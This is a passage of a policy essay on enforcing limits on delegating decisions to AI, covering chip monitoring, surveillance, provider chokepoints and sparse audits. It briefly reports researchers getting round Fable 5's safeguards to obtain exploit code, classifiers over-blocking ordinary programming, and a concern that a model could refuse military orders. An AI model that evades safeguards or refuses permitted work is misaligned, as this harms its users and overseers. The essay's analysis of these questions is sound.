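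Rationing all inference would do little to prevent decisions like these. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, the two seconds of computing for one claim cost about a tenth of a cent, while six minutes of a caseworker's time at $30 an hour costs $3. Raising the price of computing a hundredfold would bring the AI decision to only about 11 cents, but it would price out people who use AI for long research projects or to make films. A halt switch would also affect lawful users, since it would stop a hospital's work along with the forbidden decisions on the same chips.

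To enforce a limit on delegation, the inspector therefore has to look at what people ask.

| What the inspector wants to know | Where to look | Who or what has to read users' messages |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips a site has | The register and a visit | Nobody |
| Whether the chips are training a model | Electric current and volume of traffic | Nobody |
| Whether the site runs only approved models | Hashes and a re-run sample | A sealed computer reads a small sample |
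| Whether an AI settled a hiring decision | Prompts, answers and what the manager did next | A person or another AI reads whole conversations |

A manager might ask an AI to rank three hundred applicants, or to summarise each application and score it out of ten. The summaries and scores may determine the outcome just as much as the ranking would. To judge whether the AI had in effect made the decision, an inspector would need the rest of the conversation, and might need the manager's other conversations too. AI companies already face this problem when they look for dangerous uses such as hacking. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that risks often become visible only across several interactions. Anthropic announced that it would keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Even a complete record would not show what the manager did afterwards.

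Checking a sample of computations also works less well against delegation than against training. A training run involves a vast number of forbidden computations, so checking one in a million will almost certainly find some. If a firm makes three hundred forbidden requests in a year, checking at the same rate has about a 0.03% chance of finding any of them.

However, policing how AI is used would require little new equipment. The *System overview* describes a platform that could check training limits and confirm that a site runs only approved models "for non-blacklisted uses". Once the taps and records exist, a government that wants to check conversations instead of machines mainly has to change what it looks for. The politics may be harder. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers verification workable for some agreements but expects severe political obstacles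 to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields such as weapons. Offices hold fewer military secrets, but monitoring would have to cover millions of them.

### The dispute over a "surveillance state"

Soon after Plan A appeared, several people called its chip rules Orwellian. Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not one of its listed authors, replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). He argued that the rules resemble ordinary industrial regulation. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and admit inspectors. Data centres would also need strong protection against cyberattack. Those that train AI would have to publish basic facts about their work and prove that they run the code they claim to run.

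Alexander's main comparison is with prescription drugs that can be abused, such as Xanax and Adderall. American factories and pharmacies that handle them have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that doctors across the state can consult. He describes filling in the forms as a doctor, finds the system extremely annoying, and blames it for missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and most people who don't make or use these drugs never notice the rules. He expects AI chips to be easier to regulate because fewer, larger companies make them.

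He estimated that the burden of regulation on the chip industry would rise from about the 50th percentile among American industries to the 75th. A chip expert he consulted estimated that it would rise to about the 95th. He thought prices might rise by a few per cent, while the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year.

Alexander distinguishes the burdens a rule imposes directly from those that come from enforcing it. The American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and street searches, and he sees no reason why paperwork for chip factories should do the same. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, and training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, Plan A would have governments cap production through tradable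 permits or require the devices to use chips that cannot train AI.

Alexander also argues that people already accept more surveillance than they realise. In January 2026, for example, the Trump administration adopted rules that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities and certify the physical security of the sites where the chips end up. These rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, so they may cover much less of the market than Plan A would. He also cites OpenAI, where about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police to violent messages from a user who later killed eight people in Canada, but notes that Plan A calls for zero data retention in consumer AI.

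*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects to a different part of the plan, the access it would give governments to inference. On its interpretation, nearly all inference would run in places where governments could read it as plain text through taps on the optical cables. The AI Futures Project expects businesses, engineers and politicians to do most of their work with AI. Access to inference would then mean access to almost everything they do, which the paper compares to giving the government every file on everyone's computer.

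The promise of zero retention does not reassure the critic, because the cap is small and applies to relatively weak models. At half speed, 100,000 H100s could handle about 4.3 billion requests a day, each the size of the benefits claim. That would give each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users three or four requests a day, which might be enough for occasional questions but not for an agent that works all day.

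The critic's stronger point is that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either country from leaving the deal, including the threat to destroy each other's chips, but nothing similar to make them respect their citizens' privacy. Governments could drop the privacy protections and keep the rest. The ban on new open-weight models would also remove the obvious way for people to avoid the taps.

One of Plan A's authors answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives the group had considered, because fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would see less of what they did with it. He accepted that the United States and China might begin with Plan A and then drop the privacy rules, but said the same objection applies to the other plans. He also said the plan would "still work OK" without the open-weight ban and with a much larger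 share of zero-retention computing.

A commenter doubted that Plan A would make privacy worse, since the American government can already, in theory, read conversations with any model that runs on a large company's servers. Another replied that the law currently makes officials go through the company and give a reason. Officials could lie about the reason, but with a direct tap they would not need to give one.

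The critic conceded that governments will probably restrict open-weight models, but saw no reason to stop opposing the restrictions. Medium-sized firms can run such models on their own servers, and small providers can sell private access to them. As with encryption, these options may protect even people who never use them. Choosing privacy looks suspicious when only a few people do it, but not when many do.

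Alexander and the critic are both largely right, because they are discussing different parts of the system. A government learns very little about anyone's life from a register of chips and a yearly inspection, and the comparison with drug factories is fair for those measures but not for taps on inference. Even the prescription database records only what individuals bought, not what they told the doctor. The concession on zero retention matters because it suggests that a limit on training might not need readable records of most users' conversations. The same concession could not be made for a limit on delegation, since those conversations would be the main evidence.

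### How far technology can protect privacy

Hashes and sealed computers would address much of the objection if inspectors only wanted to know whether a site was training a forbidden model. The inspectors would never read a prompt themselves. The sealed computer would process a small sample and output a single word, and a power monitor would record no messages.

But a hash is useless for a later check if the operator has deleted the file, so genuine zero retention rules out this kind of inspection. If the operator keeps the file, the hash hides it from a foreign inspector, but the operator's own government can still demand it under domestic law. The technology therefore does much more to protect the United States and China from each other than to protect their citizens from either government.

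Private inference avoids some of this surveillance, because an inspector could confirm that a company ran an approved model without anyone keeping the prompts. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the user sends an encrypted prompt to a protected machine, where only the code running inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying exactly that code, which the user can check before sending anything and an auditor can check afterwards. OpenAI was testing private inference in November 2026.

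The protection is imperfect. The security researcher HD Moore sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone who used the secrets. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which offers only private inference. Three companies are too few to judge the technology by, and Miller does not conclude that protected machines are worse than ordinary ones.

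The same protected machines could enforce a limit on delegation. The approved code would include a checker that scanned each conversation, determined whether the user was handing over a forbidden decision and reported only "yes" or "no". This is probably the most private way to police use, and much better than having officials read transcripts, but the checker would still make mistakes. If 1.2 billion people each had ten conversations a week and it wrongly flagged one in a million, it would flag 12,000 innocent conversations every week. Someone would have to read those conversations or punish people based only on the checker's output.

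The checker would also be easy to repurpose. A government could use it to find people planning a strike by ordering new code, without changing the hardware. Public logs of the code, like those already used in private inference, would make such a change visible, and requiring several independent bodies to approve each new version would make it harder. One commenter on the critical essay suggested that European governments might set up mutual audits of this kind because none would want the others to read its secrets. The critic doubted that foreign citizens would get the same protection.

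### When a small machine is enough

Both designs assume that dangerous AI needs a lot of chips. Alexander accepts that countries that distrust each other could no longer make deals once university-grade equipment could train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers. He expects Plan A to have achieved its purpose before then.

Some readers of the plan are less confident. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one argued that researchers who publish freely will probably discover a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Another thought small laboratories were unlikely to manage this, since he estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. One of the plan's authors was open to tighter restrictions, but warned that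 limiting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

A firm can already delegate a task such as ranking job applicants to a downloaded model running on a few chips in its own office. MIRI's draft would allow up to 16 such chips, and Plan A would not involve searching anyone's computer for existing models. To find these machines, an enforcer would have to inspect ordinary offices and homes.

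A ban on new open-weight models would help a little. Local models would stop improving while the monitored ones got better, so a firm that needed the best AI for a difficult decision would have to use a monitored site. But a model that can rank applicants in 2030 will still be able to rank them in 2040, and a firm's gain from cheating depends on how well the model does compared with a paid employee, not with the latest AI. Chip monitoring is therefore least likely to reach routine decisions.

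Many firms will use hosted models because they are better, cheaper or easier to run. The hosting companies keep account names, payment details and usage records, which an inspector could not get from a chip register or a power meter.

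## Enforcing through AI companies and other intermediaries

A law could use what those hosting companies know. The state would require each provider, meaning a company that runs AI models for others to use, to refuse forbidden requests, instead of inspecting every firm that might let AI make a forbidden decision. It could give similar duties to the cloud companies that rent out chips and the payment companies that move the money. Each of these may be a chokepoint, a stage of supply that most activity passes through and few parties control.

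Enforcing limits through AI companies is attractive mostly because there are far fewer companies to inspect than customers. In the earlier illustration, visiting each of OpenAI's 2.5 million business customers once a year took 12,500 inspectors. OpenAI already has an account for each of them, and a regulator could inspect OpenAI with a few dozen people.

### From sign-up to cut-off

Suppose the law forbids firms to let AI choose which job applicants to interview. A provider could enforce it in five steps.

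| Step | What the provider does | Who sees the data |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Checks the firm's registration and asks what it wants the AI for | The provider, and any outside company that checks identities |
| Classify the use | Scans conversations for forbidden requests with a smaller AI system called a classifier | Software, and staff who review doubtful cases |
| Refuse or limit | Declines to rank the applicants, but still answers questions about a single application | Nobody new |
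| Report | Sends the authority the firm's name and the conversations in question | The authority, for reported customers only |
| Cut off | Closes the account and warns other providers | Every provider that gets the warning |

If AI companies enforced the limits, the authority would see far less than if it tapped a data centre's cables. But a provider that cuts off a firm has to warn its competitors, or the firm could open an account with one of them the same day. Those warnings amount to a blacklist, and a firm put on it by mistake would lose access to most AI at once.

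The regulator could check the providers without reading any customer's messages. Its staff, posing as ordinary firms, would open accounts, ask for forbidden rankings and count how often the providers refused.

Cloud and payment companies know less than AI companies about how customers use AI. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, but often not what the customer's software does with them. A payment company can see that a chain of shops pays for AI every month, but that is lawful and doesn't show how the shops use it. These companies would be most useful against an AI provider that ignored the rules, since they could switch off its computers or stop its income.

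### The banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the weakest point in the business of spam email. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites and bought some of the medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software on sale. The 76 purchases for which they got payment details went through 13 banks. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the amount of spam advertising them.

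The sellers could replace almost everything else. They could choose from thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers, and a new web address could cost less than a dollar. But a new account for card payments involved fees and vetting, and Levchenko and colleagues found nobody who would open one in under five days. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found only one new bank.

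Their study measured how concentrated the banking was but did not test what would happen if someone closed the accounts. From late 2011, brand owners tried to get them closed. They bought from the sites, identified the banks and complained to the card networks, and most of the accounts they reported disappeared within a month. Many sellers found another bank. Several sellers of pirated software stopped trading, at least for a while, after one software company pursued every new account they opened. Other sellers disguised medicine sales as groceries or cosmetics, or kept out undercover buyers by demanding identity documents, a check that also drove away real customers. AI providers could likewise learn to recognise a regulator's test accounts.

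Inconvenience alone may deter people from using an alternative. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked database of a service that attacked websites for a fee. When the service lost PayPal and moved to Bitcoin, customers who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. A manager who has to install and run an AI model to get a forbidden ranking might give up just as easily.

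### Four months without cheap methamphetamine

When the American government disrupted the supply of methamphetamine ingredients in mid-1995, the price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20% (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009, *The War on Drugs*). Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by half, and use among people under arrest fell by 55%. Few drug-enforcement operations have had effects this large. But the price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within eighteen months. Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

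Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes the study's conclusion that the operation worked because the supply of ingredients was highly concentrated, and that it may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin. But after a 1989 American law regulated the chemicals used to make all three drugs, the price of heroin rose by 93%, with effects lasting two to five years, according to *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets* by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray.

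In that review, 14 of the 37 controls on drug ingredients worked. The other 23 targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, dealt only with small operations, or lost their effect as suppliers found other sources and routes. The effects of the successful controls lasted from a few months to seven years. Most of the studies compare a market before and after a new rule, so some of the changes may have had other causes.

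Controls on small producers can also leave the market to bigger ones. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) found in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective* that state rules on over-the-counter medicines cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%. But according to Brookings (2024), production has shifted to large operations in Mexico, and the many substitute ingredients make enforcement harder. In the DEA's *Methamphetamine Profiling Program* (2025), samples seized in the United States in 2022 averaged 96.6% purity. Their main ingredient was phenyl-2-propanone, which producers can use instead of the restricted cold medicines.

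### Ozone gases and the air that gave them away

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, protects the ozone layer by controlling the production of gases such as CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Governments could regulate the chemical plants without inspecting every refrigerator. Law-abiding manufacturers could also switch to replacement chemicals, so complying cost them relatively little. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell for years, and the worldwide phase-out of the gas took effect in 2010.

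The decline in CFC-11 then slowed. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, concluded from air measurements that emissions were rising again. A second team used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where annual emissions had risen by about 7,000 tonnes since 2013. Chinese officials reported finding some banned gases in factory inspections, but far less than the air measurements implied. They also reported that people had been arrested and plants demolished.

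*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 26% from 2018 to 2019. The illegal production was too small to undo the recovery of the ozone layer, but it could have delayed that recovery if production had continued, according to Inside Climate News' *Scientists Track a Banned Climate Pollutant’s Mysterious Rise to East China*.

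This is the most successful of the cases, but detection took about five years and depended heavily on where the monitoring stations happened to be. The Conversation (2019) points to gaps in the networks that measure regional emissions. Delegation to AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere to measure, so if a provider secretly allowed forbidden decisions, no outside instrument would register the total.

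### Millions of reports about suspicious money

Banks have used all five steps against money laundering for decades. They check who their customers are, use software to flag unusual payments, review those payments and report suspicious ones to the authorities. They usually aren't allowed to tell the customer about the report. They can also close the account. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network.

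Banks see no follow-up on most of the suspicious activity reports they file. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group, surveyed 19 American banks that together had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the bank's reports. If that rate applied to all the reports, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that European authorities confiscated only about 1.1% of criminal profits between 2010 and 2014. These figures probably understate the benefit, since an old report can help a later investigation and nobody counts the criminals who avoided banks. Banks also have an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome. Still, the number of reports is a poor measure of how much crime the system prevents.

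Much of this paperwork results from companies' incentives. Suppose, for illustration, that a company expects a $1 million fine for each violation it fails to report, while an unnecessary report costs it $50. It would save money on average by reporting any customer with more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being a violator. An AI provider under the same rule would send the authority many innocent conversations. The law could counter this by penalising careless reports as well as missed violations, or by judging providers on how they handle the regulator's test accounts.

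### How well would AI providers do?

AI meets one of the conditions for a good chokepoint because only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest public models. Businesses can get Anthropic's Claude Fable models only from Anthropic or through a few large cloud services.

Providers already classify and refuse requests for other reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests during a conversation, and later analysis for patterns of misuse. When the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company has also promised to tell the government about significant patterns of misuse.

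Whether AI companies should report individual users to the police is less settled. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, OpenAI had banned the Canadian killer's account months before the shooting, but its managers decided not to call the police because they saw no credible, imminent plan.

A limit on delegation would be harder to enforce than a limit on hacking. A request for attack software is usually recognisable, but a request to summarise a job application may not reveal whether the summary will decide who gets an interview. Passing the request to an older model would not help, because that model can rank applicants too. Even for hacking, Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, and after it improved one classifier in June 2026, ordinary programming work was interrupted more often. Enforcing a limit on delegation with similar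 caution would hinder a caseworker who only wanted a long claim file summarised before deciding the claim herself.

Identification is the least developed step. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time when the government demanded it in June 2026. The rules for the hardware business are more developed. Under the US chip-export rules of January 2026, chipmakers must verify their customers and prove that those customers verify their own. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the rules also require independent tests of the chips' performance and certification that customers will not disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without telling the US government. The government could use these rules to find out who rents a large group of chips, but not which decisions the renter's customers hand to AI.

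The biggest weakness is that violators can switch to downloadable models, which work without a provider. In the earlier market model, where cheating gave a 20% yearly advantage, inspectors had to make about 17% of violators comply each year. Suppose that 80 of every 100 violators use obedient providers, and that these providers catch 40 of the 80 in a year. Half of those 40 give up, and half switch to a downloaded model. The providers have then made 20% of all violators comply, slightly more than the 17% needed.

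But 40 of the 80 remaining violators now run their own models. If nothing else changes, the providers will make only 12.5% comply in the second year, and violations will spread. New violators who start with a hosted model would slow this decline in enforcement, and better downloadable models would speed it up.

How quickly violators can switch to a downloadable model depends on the decision they use AI for. The same essay predicted that downloadable models would match Fable 5 within six to twelve months, so a firm that needed the most capable AI would have to wait, while one that only wanted to rank job applicants could switch immediately.

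A government could forbid cloud companies to host unapproved models, but Alexander doubts that an American ban on hosting Chinese models would achieve much. He thinks a Chinese ban on producing unapproved models would work, since China makes most of them. He also thinks foreign hosted services are easier to control, because foreign companies generally comply when the United States tells them to block American users.

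### Private inspectors

Making companies do the checking keeps most records away from the state, but it gives those companies a reason to look at much more of what their customers do. For example, since October 2021 Mastercard has required adult websites to give it temporary login details on request so that it can view material behind a paywall, according to the *Mastercard Impact Report* by the Free Speech Coalition, a trade group for the adult industry. Mastercard had a good reason to look, because the rules were meant to keep out illegal material, including images of child abuse. But it got this access through its contracts, without the warrant that police might have needed.

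Enforcing a limit on delegation would give AI companies similar access to the work of ordinary offices. They would see which decisions their customers found difficult, what staff thought of job applicants, and perhaps the plans of their own competitors. A law could require providers to keep enforcement data apart from the rest of their business and delete it after a short time. Running an approved checker on a protected machine, as in private inference, would also limit what the provider's staff could read.

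### Nineteen days without Claude Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected partners in cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it cut off all of them. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

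The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for government-approved American organisations, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

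The government had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws, and officials could not know at first how serious the new technique was. Suspending a model for a few weeks is also easier to reverse than a successful cyberattack. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a statement reproduced in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Most of the public evidence that the danger was small comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring its product.

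No general law required that approval. An executive order of 2 June had set up a framework for the government to vet advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but the order described participation as voluntary, and officials had not finished designing the framework. OpenAI also temporarily limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

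Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the Fable settlement but warned of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to the email company Paubox. Anthropic asked for laws that apply equally to all leading developers. It also promised the government earlier access to its models, which Fortune (2026) interprets as an attempt to avoid further delays.

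The episode shows how powerful a chokepoint can be. With one letter to one company, the government removed a model from users worldwide without visiting any of them. It meant to cut off only foreigners, but it cut off everyone because the company could not carry out the first step, identifying its customers. Better identification would have spared Americans, but it would also let a government cut off a nationality, a newspaper or an opposition party much more precisely.

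Cutting off access to AI models through their providers may also make this kind of enforcement less effective. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses that models "can be pulled at a moment's notice", and that they may need open models they can own. Firms that take this advice move out of the providers' control. A law could reduce firms' fear of losing access by requiring a court order, published reasons and a quick appeal before the state cuts off a whole model or a whole group of users, with a short exception for emergencies.

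### When the provider says no to the state

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to limit what its own government could delegate to Claude. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) recounts.

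Anthropic believes a company should be able to refuse to support these uses, and it argued in court that the government was punishing it for saying so. The government argued that a supplier able to influence how its models behave is itself a security risk. If an army relied on such a model, the model could refuse an order during an operation. Many people who dislike autonomous weapons might still prefer that elected officials, rather than a company's managers, decide whether the country has them.

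In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument about the company's influence over its models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

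The rulings concern military procurement and do not decide whether a legislature could require providers to refuse forbidden uses. But they are relevant to who could enforce such a law against the state's own agencies. A provider that refuses a shop's request risks losing one customer, while refusing a ministry's may lose it all its government business, so it has good reason to allow the benefits agency's claims system. Enforcing a limit on public agencies would need a court or an independent auditor that does not depend on selling to them.

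## Sparse audits and heavy penalties

Whoever does the auditing, most firms and agencies under a limit will not see an auditor in any given year. An enforcer could try to make up for rare checks with large penalties. Suppose a firm gains *g* by breaking the rule, the enforcer catches a violator with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. A violator loses *pF* on average, so a firm that looks only at its average profit will obey if *pF* is greater than *g*. A one-in-ten chance of a $20 million fine and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 billion fine both cost $2 million on average, but the second takes only a hundredth as many inspections.

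The classic version of this argument is the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974), first published in 1968. Becker counts the cost of crime to society as the harm from offences, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the burden of punishment. Catching more offenders takes more police, judges and juries, but a larger fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. If offenders respond only to the chance of being punished, *p*, multiplied by the fine, *F*, the cheapest policy is to let *p* fall close to zero and raise *F* to match. The case is stronger if offenders dislike risk, since a small chance of a ruinous fine then deters them more than a certain fine of the same average cost. It is weaker if they like risk, and Becker thought the crime statistics of his day suggested that many did.

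In 1972 the economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied similar reasoning to tax. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide, and each hidden dollar saves *t*, the tax rate. An audit happens with probability *p* and reveals all the hidden income. The taxpayer must then pay *s* times that income, so each hidden dollar costs *ps* on average. Taxpayers will hide some income whenever *ps* is less than *t*, though the more risk-averse will hide less. If the tax rate is 30% and the payment is 60% of the hidden income, the chance of an audit must be at least 50% for taxpayers to declare everything. If auditors reach only 0.3% of taxpayers, the payment must be at least 100 times the hidden income at the same tax rate.

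### Three hundred checks among a million firms

Suppose, for example, that 1% of a million firms violate a limit on delegation, and that inspectors pick 300 firms at random and recognise every violation they meet. The chance that all 300 comply is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violator. Two inspectors who each visit 200 sites a year could complete these audits within a year.

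Yet each violator has only a 300 in a million (0.03%) chance of a visit. If cheating brings in $1 million, the penalty has to exceed $3.3 billion to deter it, which is more than almost any of these firms could pay. A larger programme that audits 2% of firms and catches half of the violators it audits would catch 1% of all violators, so the penalty would have to exceed $100 million.

| Firms audited in a year | Audited violators caught | Each violator's risk | Penalty that offsets a $1 million gain | Inspectors |
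|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | All | 0.03% | $3.3 billion | 2 |
| 20,000 | Half | 1% | $100 million | 100 |
| 200,000 | Half | 10% | $10 million | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Half | 50% | $2 million | 5,000 |

Better evidence can replace some visits. If audits caught nine violators in ten instead of half, the programme with 100 inspectors would need a penalty of about $56 million.

Sparse audits work almost entirely through fear of the penalty. If cheating brings a 20% yearly advantage, inspectors must convert 17% of violators to compliance each year to keep violations from spreading. At a 50% advantage, they must convert 33%. A programme that catches 1% a year falls far short of both figures, so unless the penalty persuades the other 99% to stop, violations will spread almost as fast as they would with no inspectors.

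### What arms inspectors sample for

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also check only a sample of what a country declares. Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the agency decides how many items to measure based on the chance of finding at least one defective item when enough are defective to supply a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. For plutonium, that quantity is 8 kg.

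Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann give the usual formula for sample size in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*. If a store holds *N* items, *m* of them defective, and the inspectors accept a probability β of missing every defect, they need to sample *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*m*)) items.

Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers, each with 1 kg of plutonium. An operator who wants 8 kg could empty eight of them, and inspectors who accept a 5% chance of missing all eight must check 313 containers. The operator could instead take 10 grams from each of 800 containers, which a quick measurement would probably miss. But because so many containers would be short, inspectors would need only four precise measurements under the formula. Inspectors can therefore check many containers quickly and a few very carefully. The formula slightly overstates the number of measurements needed, and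 Krieger and Burr calculate that an exact version would require at most three fewer.

With a million firms and 10,000 violators, the same formula gives the 300 checks in the earlier illustration. If there were only 100 violators, inspectors would need about 29,500 checks for the same chance of finding one.

Sampling deters a state that owns 1,000 containers of plutonium because a single empty one incriminates it. A firm answers only for itself, so a chain of shops is not deterred if inspectors will almost certainly catch some firm but probably a different one. Random checks on AI hardware can deter cheating as they do for plutonium when one operator is responsible for the whole site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its plans to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

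A treaty could still use a sample of 300 firms to test whether a country enforces the limit at home. One violator would prove little, because even a diligent government will miss some. Suppose the treaty tolerates violations by 1% of firms, and foreign inspectors accuse the government of failing to enforce the limit if they find seven or more violators. A country where 1% of firms violate the limit would have about a 3% chance of being falsely accused, while one where 3% do would have about an 80% chance of being caught. The test requires few inspections, but it hardly changes the penalty that any single firm can expect for cheating.

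### Why most people declare their wages

Real audit rates are closer to the top of the table than the bottom. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had examined 0.36% of individual returns and 0.57% of corporation returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. If the chance of an audit were all that mattered, Allingham and Sandmo's model would predict that nearly everyone would cheat.

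A Danish experiment helps explain why that doesn't happen. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits found substantial evasion of tax on income that only the taxpayer reported, but almost none on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported. Since third parties reported most income, evasion was modest overall. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties reported.

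Random selection makes this strong evidence that audits and threats change behaviour. True evasion was probably higher than the audits found, because even a thorough auditor can miss cash payments. Danish taxpayers may be unusually honest, but honesty alone would not explain why they evaded tax on one kind of income and not on the other. A wage earner who hides a salary faces a risk of being caught far above the audit rate, because the employer's report will not match the tax return.

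American enforcement relies on such reports too. The IRS received 4.5 billion of them in fiscal 2025, and its software compares them with tax returns. The agency closed 987,460 mismatch cases that year, about twice its 497,621 audits, according to its *Compliance presence*.

Enforcing a limit on delegation would require reports from third parties, similar to the wage reports that employers send to tax authorities. Companies that sell hiring software could send the inspectorate a yearly list of their customers, with the number of applicants the software ranked for each. A firm that claimed its managers had read every application would then have to explain why it had used software to rank them. The list would contain no conversations, and because it covered every customer, it would not single out any of them as a suspect. It also would not show whether a manager had reviewed the ranking. No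 supplier would report a firm that used a downloaded model, so from outside it would look like a firm that uses no AI.

Audit rates can also fall quickly. The IRS lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. Officials paused new audits of small businesses and the self-employed from March 2025 to the end of the fiscal year, the tax blog Taxgirl (2026) reports. Tax revenue still reached a record $5.3 trillion, but incomes can grow while enforcement shrinks, and employers went on reporting wages, so the record does not show that audits are useless. A limit on delegation enforced only by audits would be vulnerable to such cuts. If a budget cut reduced the audit rate from 2% to 1%, the penalty in the illustration would have to double to $200 million.

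### Certainty against severity

Research on crime suggests that raising the chance of detection deters most offenders more than raising the penalty does, although doubling either has the same effect in the formula *pF*. Nagin (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and found that increasing police presence consistently deters crime, whereas making long prison sentences longer has at most a modest effect.

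In his later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing. One examined a California law under which people with two convictions for serious crimes faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. These people were arrested about 20% less often than people who had also been tried for a second serious crime but were convicted of a lesser one. The extra years in prison probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have.

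Three other studies found that harsher penalties had no clear effect on crime. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors moved gun cases against people with criminal records to the federal courts, where sentences were much longer, but gun homicides did not fall noticeably compared with those in similar cities. In Florida, offending barely changed when young people turned 18 and became subject to the harsher adult courts. In a national survey, young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes.

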